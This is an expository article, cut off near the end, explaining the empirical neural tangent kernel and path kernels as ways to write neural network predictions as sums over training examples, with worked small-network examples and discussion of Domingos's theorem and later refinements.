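# Explaining neural network predictions with the empirical neural tangent kernel

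## Background: gradients as a measure of similarity

The empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) measures how similar two inputs are for a particular neural network by comparing how the network's outputs on them respond to small changes in its parameters. Researchers first studied tangent kernels to understand how very wide networks train. They have since also used them to build surrogates, which are simpler models that can stand in for a trained network. Each of a surrogate's predictions is a weighted sum over the training examples, so a person can look up which examples carry the most weight.

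A neural network is a function f(x;θ). The input x might be an image or the composition of a chemical compound, and θ is a long list of adjustable numbers, the parameters. Take the output to be a single number for now (a network that sorts inputs into many classes has one output per class, and its kernel needs some extra care). Training starts from examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ and a loss, which measures how badly the outputs miss the labels. The squared loss will do here:

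L(θ) = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ;θ) − yᵢ)²

Gradient descent lowers the loss in many small steps. Each step computes how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters from one moment in training.

The loss depends on the parameters only through the outputs, so the basic quantity is how fast each output changes with each parameter. For one input at one checkpoint, these rates form a list with one number per parameter, the gradient ∇f(x;θ) of the output with respect to θ. This list is the input's tangent features. The eNTK is the inner product of two such lists (multiply them entry by entry and add up the results):

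K(x,x') = ∇f(x;θ)·∇f(x';θ)

### Why a shared response counts as similarity

Suppose someone wants to raise the output at x by a small amount ε while disturbing the parameters as little as possible. The parameters should then move along the tangent features of x, by ε∇f(x;θ)/‖∇f(x;θ)‖². Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, asked what this same move does to the output at some other input x'. To first order, that output changes by

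ε K(x,x') / K(x,x).

If the ratio is close to 1, correcting the network at x in this way changes the output at x' by about the same amount as the output at x, and in that sense the network does not distinguish the two inputs. If the ratio is zero, the output at x' does not change. If it is negative, raising one output lowers the other.

Ordinary training makes such moves for all the examples at once. With the squared loss and a small step size η, one step of gradient descent changes the output at any input x by roughly

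η Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ;θ)) K(x,xᵢ).

Each training example contributes to the change in the prediction at x in proportion to its remaining error and its similarity to x. This is why the eNTK is relevant to explaining predictions. Adding up these contributions over a training run leads to the path kernel.

Inputs can also be compared by their activations (the numbers the neurons pass to one another), but this requires a fairly arbitrary choice of a layer, or of weights for combining several layers. Comparing gradients avoids that choice. In a plain network without shared weights, the gradient for a given weight is the activation entering through that weight times the effect of the receiving neuron on the output. The inner product of two gradients therefore combines activations from every layer, and, as Charpiat and colleagues point out, the weighting comes from the network itself. They also prove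 that for a broad class of networks with one output, two inputs with identical tangent features must get identical outputs. The converse is false, which is desirable because two inputs can get the same output for unrelated reasons.

Their interest in the question came from a puzzling result with satellite images. They had trained networks to align the images with maps of buildings, using badly aligned maps as training data. After three rounds of training and realigning, the median error fell from 18 pixels to 3.5, far better than the labels the networks had trained on. They attribute this to the label errors averaging out over similar inputs, an explanation that requires some account of which inputs are similar *for the network*.

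The eNTK is specific to a network at a given checkpoint. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that it also depends on the parameterization, meaning the way the parameters encode the function. Two networks can therefore compute the same function and still have different kernels.

### A network small enough to check by hand

All of this is easy to see in a network with one hidden neuron and no nonlinearity:

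f(x) = a(w·x)

Here a is a single number and w is a list of numbers as long as the input. Give it two inputs, x1 = (1,0) and x2 = (0,1). The derivative of the output with respect to a is w·x, and the derivative with respect to w is ax. The tangent features are these two pieces placed end to end, so their inner product is

K(x,x') = (w·x)(w·x') + a²(x·x').

Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) study the same model in *Get rich quick* because they can solve its training dynamics exactly. Their kernel matrix reduces to this formula when both layers have a learning rate of 1.

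At a = 1 and w = (1,0), the tangent features of x1 are (1,1,0) and those of x2 are (0,0,1), so K(x1,x1) = 2, K(x2,x2) = 1 and K(x1,x2) = 0. A small correction to the output at one input does not change the output at the other. For example, changing w to (1,ε) raises the output at x2 from 0 to ε, while the output at x1 stays at 1.

The kernel, too, depends on how the function is parameterized. With a = 2 and w = (½,0), the network computes the same function as before, but K(x1,x1) is 4.25 and K(x2,x2) is 4. At the first setting, x1 had twice the self-similarity of x2, and now the two are nearly equal. The kernel also changes whenever training changes a or w, which will matter once training continues past the checkpoint that the surrogate explains.

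### Kernel machines and kernel ridge regression

A kernel is a symmetric function of two inputs that behaves like an inner product of their features. Formally, the matrix of its values on any finite set of inputs must be positive semidefinite. A kernel machine uses a kernel to measure similarity. Its output is a weighted sum of the similarities between the query and the training examples, plus an optional offset.

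Kernel ridge regression is the standard way to find the weights when the labels are numerical. It fits a linear model φ(x)·v by choosing the coefficient vector v that minimizes the squared error on the training set plus a penalty λ‖v‖², which discourages large coefficients. When φ(x) is the tangent features, v has as many entries as the network has parameters. But the best v is always a weighted sum of the training examples' feature vectors, so we only need to find one weight per training example, and the features enter the calculation only through their inner products. Results of this type are called representer theorems, and Petersen and Zech (2025) prove this one for the squared loss in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*.

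Write X for the training inputs and y for the list of their labels. K(X,X) is the table of similarities among the training inputs, K(x,X) is the row of similarities between the query and each of them, and I is the identity matrix. The prediction is

K(x,X)(K(X,X)+λI)⁻¹y.

To split this up, group the last two factors into a list of weights, α = (K(X,X)+λI)⁻¹y. What remains is a plain sum:

prediction at x = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x,xᵢ)

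Each training example has exactly one term, its weight αᵢ times its similarity to the query. The similarity depends only on the query and that example, but the weight can depend on every label and every similarity in the training set, because the inverse matrix combines them.

As an example, suppose the two-input network has a = 1 and w = (1,0), the labels are 3 for x1 and 2 for x2, and λ = 1. The similarity table has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each weight is the label divided by the diagonal entry plus λ. This gives 3/(2+1) = 1 for x1 and 2/(1+1) = 1 for x2. The query (1,1) has similarity 2 to x1 and 1 to x2, so the prediction is 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3, with 2 coming from x1 and 1 from x2.

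The network itself outputs 1 on that query. This is not a contradiction, because nobody has trained the network on these labels. Kernel ridge regression gives a prediction that is a sum of contributions from the training examples for any kernel and any labels, so the sum explains a network only if the kernel machine's outputs approximate the network's.

### Infinitely wide networks, and real ones

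The match has been proved in one idealized case. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) studies fully connected networks with random initial parameters and a particular scaling of the weights, as the number of neurons in each hidden layer goes to infinity. The tangent kernel at the start of training is normally random because the parameters are, but in this limit it converges to a deterministic function that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the spread of the initial parameters. It then stays fixed during training, because individual neurons change less as the layers get wider, even though their combined effect on the output remains large enough to fit the data. For the squared loss, training to convergence therefore gives kernel regression with this fixed kernel and λ shrinking to zero, plus a term that comes from the random function the network computed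 at the start. This term is zero at the training inputs but generally not elsewhere.

In finite networks, the kernel can change during training. Jacot and colleagues saw it grow over 200 training steps, clearly at a width of 500 neurons per layer and much less at 10,000. The regime in which the kernel barely changes is usually called "lazy". Kunin and colleagues recount an earlier result that a finite network whose output starts at zero also becomes lazy if its output is multiplied by a large enough factor, though this often increases test error. In the "rich" regime, the network learns features, meaning that its internal representations adapt to the task and its kernel changes with them. A fixed kernel cannot describe this, a limitation that Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, treat as basic to the theory. According to *Statistical Properties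 of Training & Generalization* (2026), many practical networks are far from the lazy limit, and their kernels move toward the function the network has to learn.

Training can greatly improve the eNTK's predictions. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta, 2026) describes a network that uses only a material's chemical composition to predict the temperature at which it becomes superconducting. The network has a mean error of 2.11 kelvin. Kernel ridge regression has a mean error of 2.24 kelvin with the eNTK from the trained network, and 21.7 kelvin with the kernel from the random starting parameters. So nearly everything useful in the trained network's kernel came from training. Similar average errors do not prove that the network and the kernel machine agree on each compound, which is a stricter test. Explaining a real network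 therefore requires an eNTK from a stated checkpoint, and the infinite-width theorem offers no guarantee for that kernel.

### Writing a prediction as a sum, or predicting a removal

An explanation by examples may answer either of two questions, and people run them together all the time.

When a kernel machine is used as a surrogate for a neural network, its output can be written as a sum over training examples. In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) define a training example's attribution as its weight times its similarity to the query, plus an equal share of the offset. The attributions therefore add up to the surrogate's output.

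The other question is what would change if an example were missing from the training set. *STRIDE* (2026), a work on tracing outputs back to training data, defines the exact effect of a single example as the change in the loss on the target after retraining from scratch without that example. Retraining once for each example usually takes far too much computation, so researchers are interested in estimates such as influence functions, which come from robust statistics. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes them as measuring the effect of giving one example infinitesimally more weight.

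In the worked example, the two answers happen to be the same. Because K(x1,x2) = 0, removing x2 leaves the weight of x1 unchanged, and the prediction falls from 3 to 2, which is exactly the term that belonged to x2. Suppose the training set also contains a second copy of x1 with the same label. Each copy then gets a weight of 0.6 and contributes 1.2, x2 still contributes 1, and the prediction is 3.4. If one copy is deleted and the model is refitted, the prediction returns to 3. The deleted copy's term was 1.2, but the output changes by only 0.4 because the remaining copy's weight rises to make up most of the loss.

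Both numbers are correct. The first is an entry in the sum, and the second is a forecast of what refitting does. Removal effects don't have to add up. Removing either copy alone lowers the prediction by 0.4, but removing both lowers it by 2.4. Duplicates are about the simplest case in which additivity fails, and *STRIDE* identifies additivity as an assumption that many attribution methods make implicitly.

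Removing a training example from kernel ridge regression leaves the similarities among the remaining examples unchanged, so only the weights need refitting. But a real network retrained without the example generally ends at different parameters, so its tangent features change too. A sum computed at the old checkpoint doesn't account for this change.

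## Writing a prediction as an exact sum over the course of training

A small step of gradient descent changes the output at x by a sum of contributions, one from each training example. Over a whole training run, these changes add up to the difference between the network's final and initial outputs at x. In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, Domingos (2020) turned this observation into a theorem and drew bold conclusions from it.

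### From one step to the whole run

The proof starts with gradient flow, the idealization in which the steps are infinitely small and the parameters move along a smooth curve:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

The loss can be any sum of per-example losses that are differentiable in the network's output. We write ℓ'ᵢ(t) for the derivative of example i's loss with respect to the network's output on that example at time t. For the squared loss, ℓ'ᵢ is f(xᵢ;θ) − yᵢ, so −ℓ'ᵢ is the remaining error.

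The output at a query x changes only because the parameters change, so the chain rule gives

df(x)/dt = ∇f(x;θ)·dθ/dt = −∇f(x;θ)·∇L(θ).

The loss depends on the parameters only through the outputs on the training examples. Its gradient is therefore Σᵢ ℓ'ᵢ(t)∇f(xᵢ;θ), and substituting this gives

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ ℓ'ᵢ(t) K_t(x,xᵢ),

where K_t is the eNTK at time t. Integrating from the start of training to its end at time T gives

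f_T(x) = f_0(x) − Σᵢ ∫ ℓ'ᵢ(t) K_t(x,xᵢ) dt.

This formula is exact under gradient flow for a network of any width, however much the kernel changes during training, because it calculates the change in the prediction at each moment using the kernel at that moment.

To make this look like a kernel machine, Domingos defines the path kernel as the tangent kernel accumulated over training:

P(x,x') = ∫ K_t(x,x') dt

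Multiplying and dividing each term by P(x,xᵢ) then gives

f_T(x) = f_0(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ(x) P(x,xᵢ), with aᵢ(x) = −∫ ℓ'ᵢ(t) K_t(x,xᵢ) dt / ∫ K_t(x,xᵢ) dt.

The coefficient aᵢ is the average of −ℓ'ᵢ over the training run, weighted at each moment by the similarity of x and xᵢ at that moment. The initial output f_0(x) takes the place of the offset.

### Coefficients that depend on the query

The path kernel is a kernel because it accumulates functions that are symmetric and positive semidefinite. The problem is that the weights and the offset depend on the query x, as Domingos points out directly after the proof. In an ordinary kernel machine, each training example has the same weight for every query.

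A training example can have different coefficients for two queries even when the path kernel is the same for both. Suppose training has two phases, each lasting one unit of time, and the remaining error on the example is 4 in the first phase and 1 in the second. Query A has tangent similarity 3 to the example in the first phase and 1 in the second, while query B has 1 in the first and 3 in the second. The path kernel is 4 for both queries. But the example contributes 4×3 + 1×1 = 13 to the prediction at A and 4×1 + 1×3 = 7 at B, so its coefficient, which is the contribution divided by the path kernel, is 3.25 for A and 1.75 for B. The coefficient is larger for A because A was more similar to the example when the error was larger, and the path kernel alone doesn't capture that timing.

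A suitable coefficient may not even exist, because tangent similarities can be negative. If a query's similarity to the example is 1 in the first phase and −1 in the second, the path kernel is zero, but the example still contributes 4 − 1 = 3. No finite coefficient gives 3 when multiplied by zero. The integral before the division is still well defined, so the problem comes only from forcing the result into the form of a kernel machine.

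Domingos, in the seminar slides *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*, replies that the coefficients depend on x "but only through kernels". That is true, and it is a real restriction, because apart from the initial output, the query enters the formula only through its tangent similarities to the training examples. But the formula uses those similarities at every moment of training, and one number per example doesn't capture them. Almost any function can be written as a kernel machine with suitable coefficients that vary with x, so the form alone conveys very little. The theorem is informative because it specifies how to calculate the coefficients.

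Another option is to absorb the loss derivative into the similarity. Domingos defines a loss-weighted path kernel, ∫ ℓ'ᵢ(t) K_t(x,xᵢ) dt, which makes every coefficient −1. This removes the query-dependent weights, but the function uses the loss derivative of the training example, not the query. Swapping the two inputs therefore generally changes the value, so the function is no longer a kernel in the strict sense. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, raise the same objection to a 2021 version that uses the absolute value of the loss derivative.

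The kernel is symmetric again if both sides use gradients of the loss. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) uses such a "loss path kernel", which is valid by construction, to derive a generalization bound for trained networks. But this kernel requires a label for each input, and the corresponding sum describes the loss on the query instead of the network's output.

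The sum can also account for minibatches and regularization. With minibatches, each step uses only a subset of the examples, so Domingos multiplies each example's term by 1 if the example is in the current batch and 0 otherwise. An example then contributes to a prediction only through the steps that used it. A regularization penalty on the parameters, such as weight decay, adds a term to the offset. Neither this term nor f_0(x) belongs to any training example. When training starts from a pretrained network, f_0(x) is that network's output, which could easily be most of the prediction.

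### What the theorem implies about neural networks

Domingos thinks the result makes deep networks much easier to interpret. The final parameters are the initial ones plus a weighted sum of training gradients, so one can describe them as a superposition of the training examples. People already explained predictions by looking for training examples near the query in some simple space. On this view, the path kernel identifies the right space to use.

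The sum accounts for the whole change in the output since the start of training. Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, notes that it separates the contribution of every example at every training step, so one could examine when in training each example mattered.

The full sum can still be hard to interpret. Bell and colleagues found that the individual kernel values for a small classifier did not correspond to ordinary distance from the query. Most of the contributions seemed to reflect an overall change in the network's internal representation, built from a wide range of the data. The sum may contain thousands of small entries instead of three or four similar training examples that explain the prediction. The entries also aren't independent, because all the training examples together determine the path along which the gradients are taken.

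Domingos also concludes that deep networks in effect memorize their training data and match queries against it. This seems to me the claim that the theorem supports least.

The same identity holds when gradient descent fits a straight line to a million points, even though a line has only two parameters and cannot memorize them. Because the identity holds whether or not a model can memorize its training data, it is poor evidence that a network memorizes its data.

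Domingos's most contested claim is that a network's features are the gradients of a function whose form the designer chose in advance, and that gradient descent merely selects among them. This contradicts the common view that deep learning works because networks discover useful representations of the data. Incudini, Grossi and colleagues (2022), in *The Quantum Path Kernel*, interpret the same mathematics the opposite way. They see the tangent kernel at each point of the training path as a new representation of the data, which training has adapted from the previous one, and the path kernel as a record of feature learning.

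They tried this on trainable quantum circuits, using datasets of 32 points in which the label depends on whether two coordinates have the same sign. They averaged the tangent kernels from the steps of each run and used the average in a support vector machine, a standard kernel classifier. When the circuits were deeper and the data had little noise, this classifier did better on test points than one using the tangent kernel alone. With a lot of noise, the two did about equally well.

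Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, also directly observed training reshape the kernel around the task. They trained a classifier to separate points on a circle from points inside it. For each of a few anchor points, they found the 100 training points most similar to it under the tangent kernel, scaled so that every input has similarity 1 with itself. As training went on, most of these neighbors came to share the anchor's label, whereas the nearest points by ordinary distance were a mix of both classes. On handwritten digits (MNIST) and small color photographs (CIFAR-10), similarities within a class rose and similarities between classes fell toward zero.

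This dispute is partly about what counts as learning features. The architecture fixes the set of possible gradients in advance, but training determines which of them the network ends up with, and most people would call that learning features. The theorem can't be used to settle the dispute, because the identity holds for both lazy and rich networks.

### Real training takes finite steps

Actual optimizers jump from one parameter setting θₛ to the next. Domingos assumes that the jumps are small enough for a smooth curve to approximate the path, and expects the approximation to work well in practice because learning rates have to be small anyway. The obvious way to compute the sum is to multiply the tangent kernel at each saved step by the loss derivatives and the step size η, then add the results. Bell and colleagues call this the discrete path kernel.

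The kernel at the start of a training step gives only an approximate change in output, as the small network f(x) = a(w·x) shows. The network starts at a = 1 and w = (1,0) and trains on the single input x1 = (1,0), with label 3 and step size 0.1. Its output is 1, so the remaining error is 2, and the tangent features are (1,1,0). One step adds 0.1 × 2 × (1,1,0) to the parameters, which takes a to 1.2 and w to (1.2,0). The output rises by 0.44 to 1.44. But the kernel at the start of the step is K(x1,x1) = 2, which gives a rise of only 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.40. The difference of 0.04 arises because the gradient grows during the step, and such errors can accumulate over thousands of steps.

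Bell and colleagues remove the error completely. They join θₛ to θₛ₊₁ by a straight segment, θₛ(u) = θₛ + u(θₛ₊₁ − θₛ), with u running from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the change in the output at x is the integral of its rate of change along the segment:

f(x;θₛ₊₁) − f(x;θₛ) = −η Σᵢ ℓ'ᵢ(θₛ) [∫ ∇f(x;θₛ(u)) du]·∇f(xᵢ;θₛ)

The query's gradient is averaged over the segment because the change in the output at x depends on the gradient at every point along it. The training gradients are taken at the start of the step because the optimizer used those gradients to choose the step. In the example, the query's average gradient is (1.1,1.1,0). Its inner product with (1,1,0) is 2.2, and 0.1 × 2 × 2.2 is exactly 0.44.

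The weights −ηℓ'ᵢ(θₛ) no longer depend on the query, but they do depend on the training step. Each step therefore has its own kernel machine, and the prediction is the initial output plus the sum of the kernel machines' outputs.

Bell and colleagues first trained a network with one hidden layer to classify points drawn from three Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions. With 100 integration points per training step, the sum reproduced the network's outputs to machine precision. They then trained a convolutional network on MNIST, saving the parameters at every step, and computed the sum with 1, 10 and 200 integration points. A single point gives the discrete path kernel, whose predictions did not match the network's accurately. A close match required more points, so Domingos's small-step assumption was not accurate enough, at least for this network.

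The agreement to machine precision is expected, because the identity follows from calculus and a correct computation has to reproduce the network. The experiments show that the computation is feasible for small networks and that the integration error matters, but they can't show that the individual terms make good explanations.

### Is the exact path kernel symmetric?

The formula above is symmetric in its two inputs only with the help of an extra device. It averages one input's gradient and freezes the other's, so swapping the inputs can change the value. For example, a training step might move the small network from a = 1 and w = (1,0) to w = (1,0.2), leaving a unchanged. The value is then 0 with x1 = (1,0) as the query and x2 = (0,1) as the training example, but 0.1 with the roles reversed.

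To get around this, Bell and colleagues attach a hidden tag to each input that marks whether it is a training point. Training points use the gradient from the start of the step, and all other points use the moving gradient. Each tagged input then has a single set of features, and an inner product of features is automatically symmetric and positive semidefinite, so their proof is right about tagged inputs. But the same image can have two different sets of features depending on its tag, and the resulting function need not be continuous. In the later dissertation, Bell drops the tag and acknowledges that the formula then loses its symmetry and is not a kernel. The sum is exact either way, so this hardly matters for splitting up a prediction, but it does matter for using the function in methods that require a true kernel.

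Bell and colleagues can also merge the separate kernel machines into one if the loss derivatives stay constant throughout training. For classifiers, they keep the derivatives constant by treating the final log-softmax, which turns the network's raw scores into log-probabilities, as part of the network. The cross-entropy loss is then minus the log-probability of the correct class, so its derivative is always −1 for that class and 0 for the others. The information that was in the loss derivative moves into the kernel, because the gradient of the log-probability shrinks as the network becomes confident. The merger also needs the same initial output for every input, which they get by setting the last layer's weights to zero at the start. The merger doesn't work for the squared loss, whose derivative changes as the errors shrink.

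### Momentum, Adam and the 2026 formulas

Domingos thought that the theorem probably extended to other variants of gradient descent but did not prove it. Guo and colleagues extend it to minibatch gradient descent, with and without momentum, and to the optimizers RMSprop and Adam. They replace the sequence of random steps with a continuous random process that has nearly the same average behavior. The expected output is then the initial output plus the sum over training examples, with an error of order η.

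The similarity depends on the optimizer. With momentum, earlier gradients contribute to later steps, so a training gradient from time s is compared with the query's gradient at a later time t, with a weight that decays exponentially in t − s. RMSprop and Adam rescale each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients, so the inner product has to include the same rescaling. For Adam, the error is of order √η, which shrinks much more slowly as the learning rate η falls.

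These results cover the optimizers people use in practice, but they describe averages over the random choice of batches, and the single run that produced a particular checkpoint may differ from the average. The proofs also require smooth networks, which rules out the common ReLU activation except within regions where no neuron switches on or off. Bell and colleagues' identity holds without a remainder term or averaging, and it also covers minibatches and varying step sizes. *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (2026) refines the approach by working out how curvature changes each training example's contribution.

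All these sums imply that training can't correct the output at a query whose tangent features stay orthogonal to those of every training example. Guo and colleagues describe a milder case. They trained a network with six hidden ReLU neurons, one of which was active only for inputs above 2, to fit y = 2x + 1 on inputs from 0 to 1.98. No training input activated that neuron, so training never adjusted it, but it still affected the output for larger inputs. The test loss stayed higher than in a run where all six neurons were active somewhere in the training range.

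### The cost of an exact sum

Computing the exact sum requires the parameters from every training step. For each step, Bell and colleagues load the saved network and compute the gradients for every training example, then the query's gradient at up to 200 points along the segment. With 60,000 training images and 1,000 full-batch steps, this requires 60 million training gradients for each network output, each with one entry per parameter. Each new query requires up to 200,000 more gradients. Minibatches reduce the number of training gradients, since only the examples in each batch count, but they require a record of which examples were in which batch.

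Hardly anyone saves all this, and it usually isn't available for a network that someone else trained. One compromise is to sum over a handful of checkpoints, as the attribution method TracIn does. A less demanding one is to use the eNTK from only the checkpoint being explained and fit new weights to it. This has some support from Bell, who found that the training gradients from the final step span most of the variation in what the network learned. But gradients that span the right directions can still give the wrong sum, and with only one checkpoint the identity no longer guarantees that the kernel machine will agree with the network.

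## When the kernel of a single checkpoint is enough

The exact sum over a training run uses the kernel from every step. For some networks, the final kernel alone gives the same function, even when training has changed the kernel a lot. Solving for the errors on the training examples, which the exact sum leaves as unknown functions of time, helps identify these networks.

Take the squared loss and gradient flow, and suppose the network outputs zero for every input at the start. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022), in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, arrange this by subtracting the initial network's output, which leaves the tangent features unchanged. Write r(t) for the list of remaining errors yᵢ − f(xᵢ) at time t, K(t) for the matrix of similarities among the training inputs, and k(x,t) for the row of similarities between the query and each of them. The output at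 x then changes at the rate k(x,t)·r(t), and the errors start at y and obey

dr/dt = −K(t) r(t).

If there were only one training example, K(t) would be a number and the error would shrink as exp(−∫K(s)ds). Using the same expression for a matrix gives the formula in their appendix:

f(x) = ∫₀^∞ k(x,t)·exp(−∫₀ᵗ K(s) ds) y dt

The exponential of a symmetric matrix has the same eigenvectors as the matrix, with each eigenvalue exponentiated. If the initial output isn't zero, y becomes y − f_0(X) and f_0(x) is added to the result.

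The exponential formula for a single number extends to a matrix K(t) only if K(t) commutes with its own integral up to time t, meaning that the order of multiplying them makes no difference (Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021, *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*). This condition holds if the kernel matrices at different times all commute with one another, or equivalently share a set of eigenvectors. If K(t) does not commute with its integral, the Peano–Baker series, a longer expression that keeps track of the order of multiplication, has to replace the exponential.

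The order of training phases can matter a great deal. Suppose two training examples have labels 1 and 0, both outputs start at 0, and training has two long phases. In phase A the second example's tangent features are zero, so only the first output can move. In phase B the two examples have identical tangent features, so their outputs move together. If A comes first, the first output rises to 1, both errors are zero, and B changes nothing. If B comes first, both outputs rise to ½, then A raises the first to 1 and leaves the second at ½. The plain exponential depends only on the sum of the kernels, so it gives zero error for both orders, which is wrong when B comes first.

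### The kernel stays constant

If K(t) is a fixed matrix K, it commutes with itself, and the integral of exp(−tK) over all times is K⁻¹ (assuming K is invertible). The formula becomes

f(x) = k(x)·K⁻¹y,

which is kernel ridge regression with no penalty. If training stops at time T, the weights are K⁻¹(I − exp(−TK))y instead of K⁻¹y. Stopping early therefore changes the weights, but the prediction is still a weighted sum of similarities.

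Very wide networks approach this case under the conditions of the infinite-width theorem. A 2019 theorem by Arora and colleagues, which equates trained networks with kernel regression, needs further assumptions. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists these as ReLU activations, hidden layers of equal and sufficiently large width, and test inputs of length 1.

Classifiers are harder. The cross-entropy loss on ordinary labels reaches zero only as the raw class scores, or logits, go to infinity, and the parameters then travel far enough to change the kernel even in a very wide network. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, prove that either of two changes prevents this. One is a penalty on the distance from the initial parameters. The other is to use targets that give every class a positive probability,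 as label smoothing does. With either change, the gap between the network and its linear approximation around the initial parameters shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width, for all inputs and training times at once. (Without the penalty, this holds for the logits only up to a shift common to all classes, which doesn't affect the probabilities.)

The result concerns the kernel of the logits, with the softmax counted as part of the loss. Bell and colleagues instead made the log-softmax part of the network to keep the loss derivatives constant. This choice is partly a matter of convention, but it determines the kernel.

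### The kernel changes only in scale

The constant case can't explain a network whose kernel moved. Atanasov and colleagues studied a kernel that changes shape early, while it is still tiny, and afterwards only grows:

K(x,x',t) = g(t) K∞(x,x') after time τ

Here K∞ is the final kernel and g(t) is a number that rises to 1. Before τ the kernel has size ε, so the outputs and errors can change only by an amount of order ετ. If ετ is small, the error r(τ) is still nearly y when the growth phase starts.

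From then on the matrices differ only by a factor, so they commute. Define h(t) as the integral of g from τ to t. The errors are then exp(−h(t)K∞)y, and the output at a query is

f(x) ≈ ∫ g(t) k∞(x)·exp(−h(t)K∞) y dt.

But g(t)dt is just dh, so this is the integral of k∞(x)·exp(−hK∞)y over h from zero to infinity, which is k∞(x)·K∞⁻¹y. The changing scale has dropped out. It affects how fast the network learns and has no effect on where it ends up. (A ridge penalty would spoil the cancellation, because a fixed penalty matters less when the kernel is larger.)

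The small network f(x) = a(w·x) can show this with inputs x1 = (1,0) and x2 = (0,1), now with labels 3 and 4. Let β = (0.6,0.8), the direction of the labels, and start at a = 0.1 and w = 0.1β. Gradient flow keeps a = u and w = uβ, with u² growing from 0.01 to 5, and the kernel is

K(x,x') = u²[(β·x)(β·x') + x·x'].

Only u² changes. Regression with the final kernel gives x1 a weight of 0.3 and x2 a weight of 0.4. The query (1,1) has similarity 9.2 to x1 and 10.6 to x2, so x1 contributes 2.76 and x2 contributes 4.24. These add up to 7, which is also the network's output.

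Kernels that give the same prediction can divide it differently among the training examples. Atanasov and colleagues show that when a linear network starts from very small weights, regression with the kernel from any point along its training path gives the same function. The plain kernel x·x' also gives 7 here, but it splits the 7 into 3 and 4. When only the kernel's scale changes during training, there is good reason to prefer the final kernel's split, because each of its terms equals that example's term in the exact sum over training, apart from the small early error. The same is true when the kernel is constant.

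Atanasov and colleagues describe a pattern they call silent alignment, in which the kernel adapts to the task before the loss falls noticeably. In a linear network with one hidden layer, the time the kernel takes to align doesn't depend on the size of the initial weights, but the loss falls later the smaller those weights are, so small enough initial weights separate the two phases. In deeper linear networks, both times grow at the same rate as the initial weights shrink, so the theory doesn't guarantee a separation, although alignment still came first in their experiments. Separation is also harder to achieve with several outputs, because the kernel has to finish aligning for the weakest part of the task before the network starts fitting the strongest.

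The analysis also assumes whitened data, meaning inputs transformed so that their features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones fitted the pattern well. Its kernel aligned with the labels at around time 50, and the loss and the kernel's size began to change at around 300.

Ordinary images aren't whitened. When a linear network is trained on unwhitened data, its kernel first aligns with a mixture of the task and the strongest directions in the data, and has to realign while the loss is falling. The same problem appeared in a ReLU network trained on partly whitened CIFAR-10 images. The less whitened the images were, the longer the kernel kept changing shape during training, and the further the trained network was from regression with its final kernel.

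### Weight decay in a homogeneous network

A third way to arrive at the final kernel doesn't depend on the training history. A network is homogeneous of degree L in its parameters if multiplying all of them by a positive number c multiplies every output by c^L. From here on, L is this degree, not the loss. For a ReLU network without biases, L is the number of weight layers, because each layer contributes one factor of c.

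Differentiating f(x;cθ) = c^L f(x;θ) with respect to c, and then setting c = 1, gives Euler's identity:

θ·∇f(x;θ) = L f(x;θ)

Now add weight decay, the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², to the sum of the per-example losses. At a stationary point the gradient of the total is zero, so

λθ = −Σᵢ ℓ'ᵢ ∇f(xᵢ;θ).

The parameters themselves are a weighted sum of the training examples' tangent features. Taking the inner product of both sides with ∇f(x;θ) and applying Euler's identity on the left gives

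f(x) = −(1/(Lλ)) Σᵢ ℓ'ᵢ K(x,xᵢ).

This is exact at any width and for any loss that is differentiable in the output. Each example's weight is −ℓ'ᵢ/(Lλ), which doesn't depend on the query, so this is a true kernel machine. The weight grows with the magnitude of the loss derivative at the example's output and is zero when that derivative is zero. With several outputs, each example's term also sums over its outputs, because the gradients for different classes may not be orthogonal.

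Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) derive this result from the training dynamics in an appendix to *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*. Weight decay adds −Lλf(x) to the rate of change of the output, and training reaches equilibrium when this term cancels the contribution from the training examples. For the squared loss, ℓ'ᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ, and solving for the outputs gives f(x) = k(x)·(K + LλI)⁻¹y, which is kernel ridge regression on the labels with the final kernel and a penalty of Lλ.

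The small network has degree 2. With weight decay λ = 1, its u² settles at 4 instead of 5. The errors are then 0.6 on x1 and 0.8 on x2, and the similarities to the query (1,1) are 7.36 and 8.48. The formula gives (0.6×7.36 + 0.8×8.48)/2 = 5.6, which matches the network's output of 4 × 1.4 = 5.6.

Even an exact split isn't unique. In a bias-free ReLU network, the output is also homogeneous of degree 1 in each layer separately, so the same argument works with the gradients of one layer alone. In the example, the contributions of x1 and x2 are about 2.21 and 3.39 with the full kernel, 2.02 and 3.58 with the gradient for a, and 2.4 and 3.2 with the gradient for w. Each pair adds up to 5.6.

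Many common components break the formula:

- **Biases.** A bias in the first layer is harmless, but a later one scales by a different power of c than the signal it joins.
- **Activations and attention.** Tanh, sigmoid and GELU aren't homogeneous, and neither is the softmax inside an attention layer, so standard transformers don't qualify.
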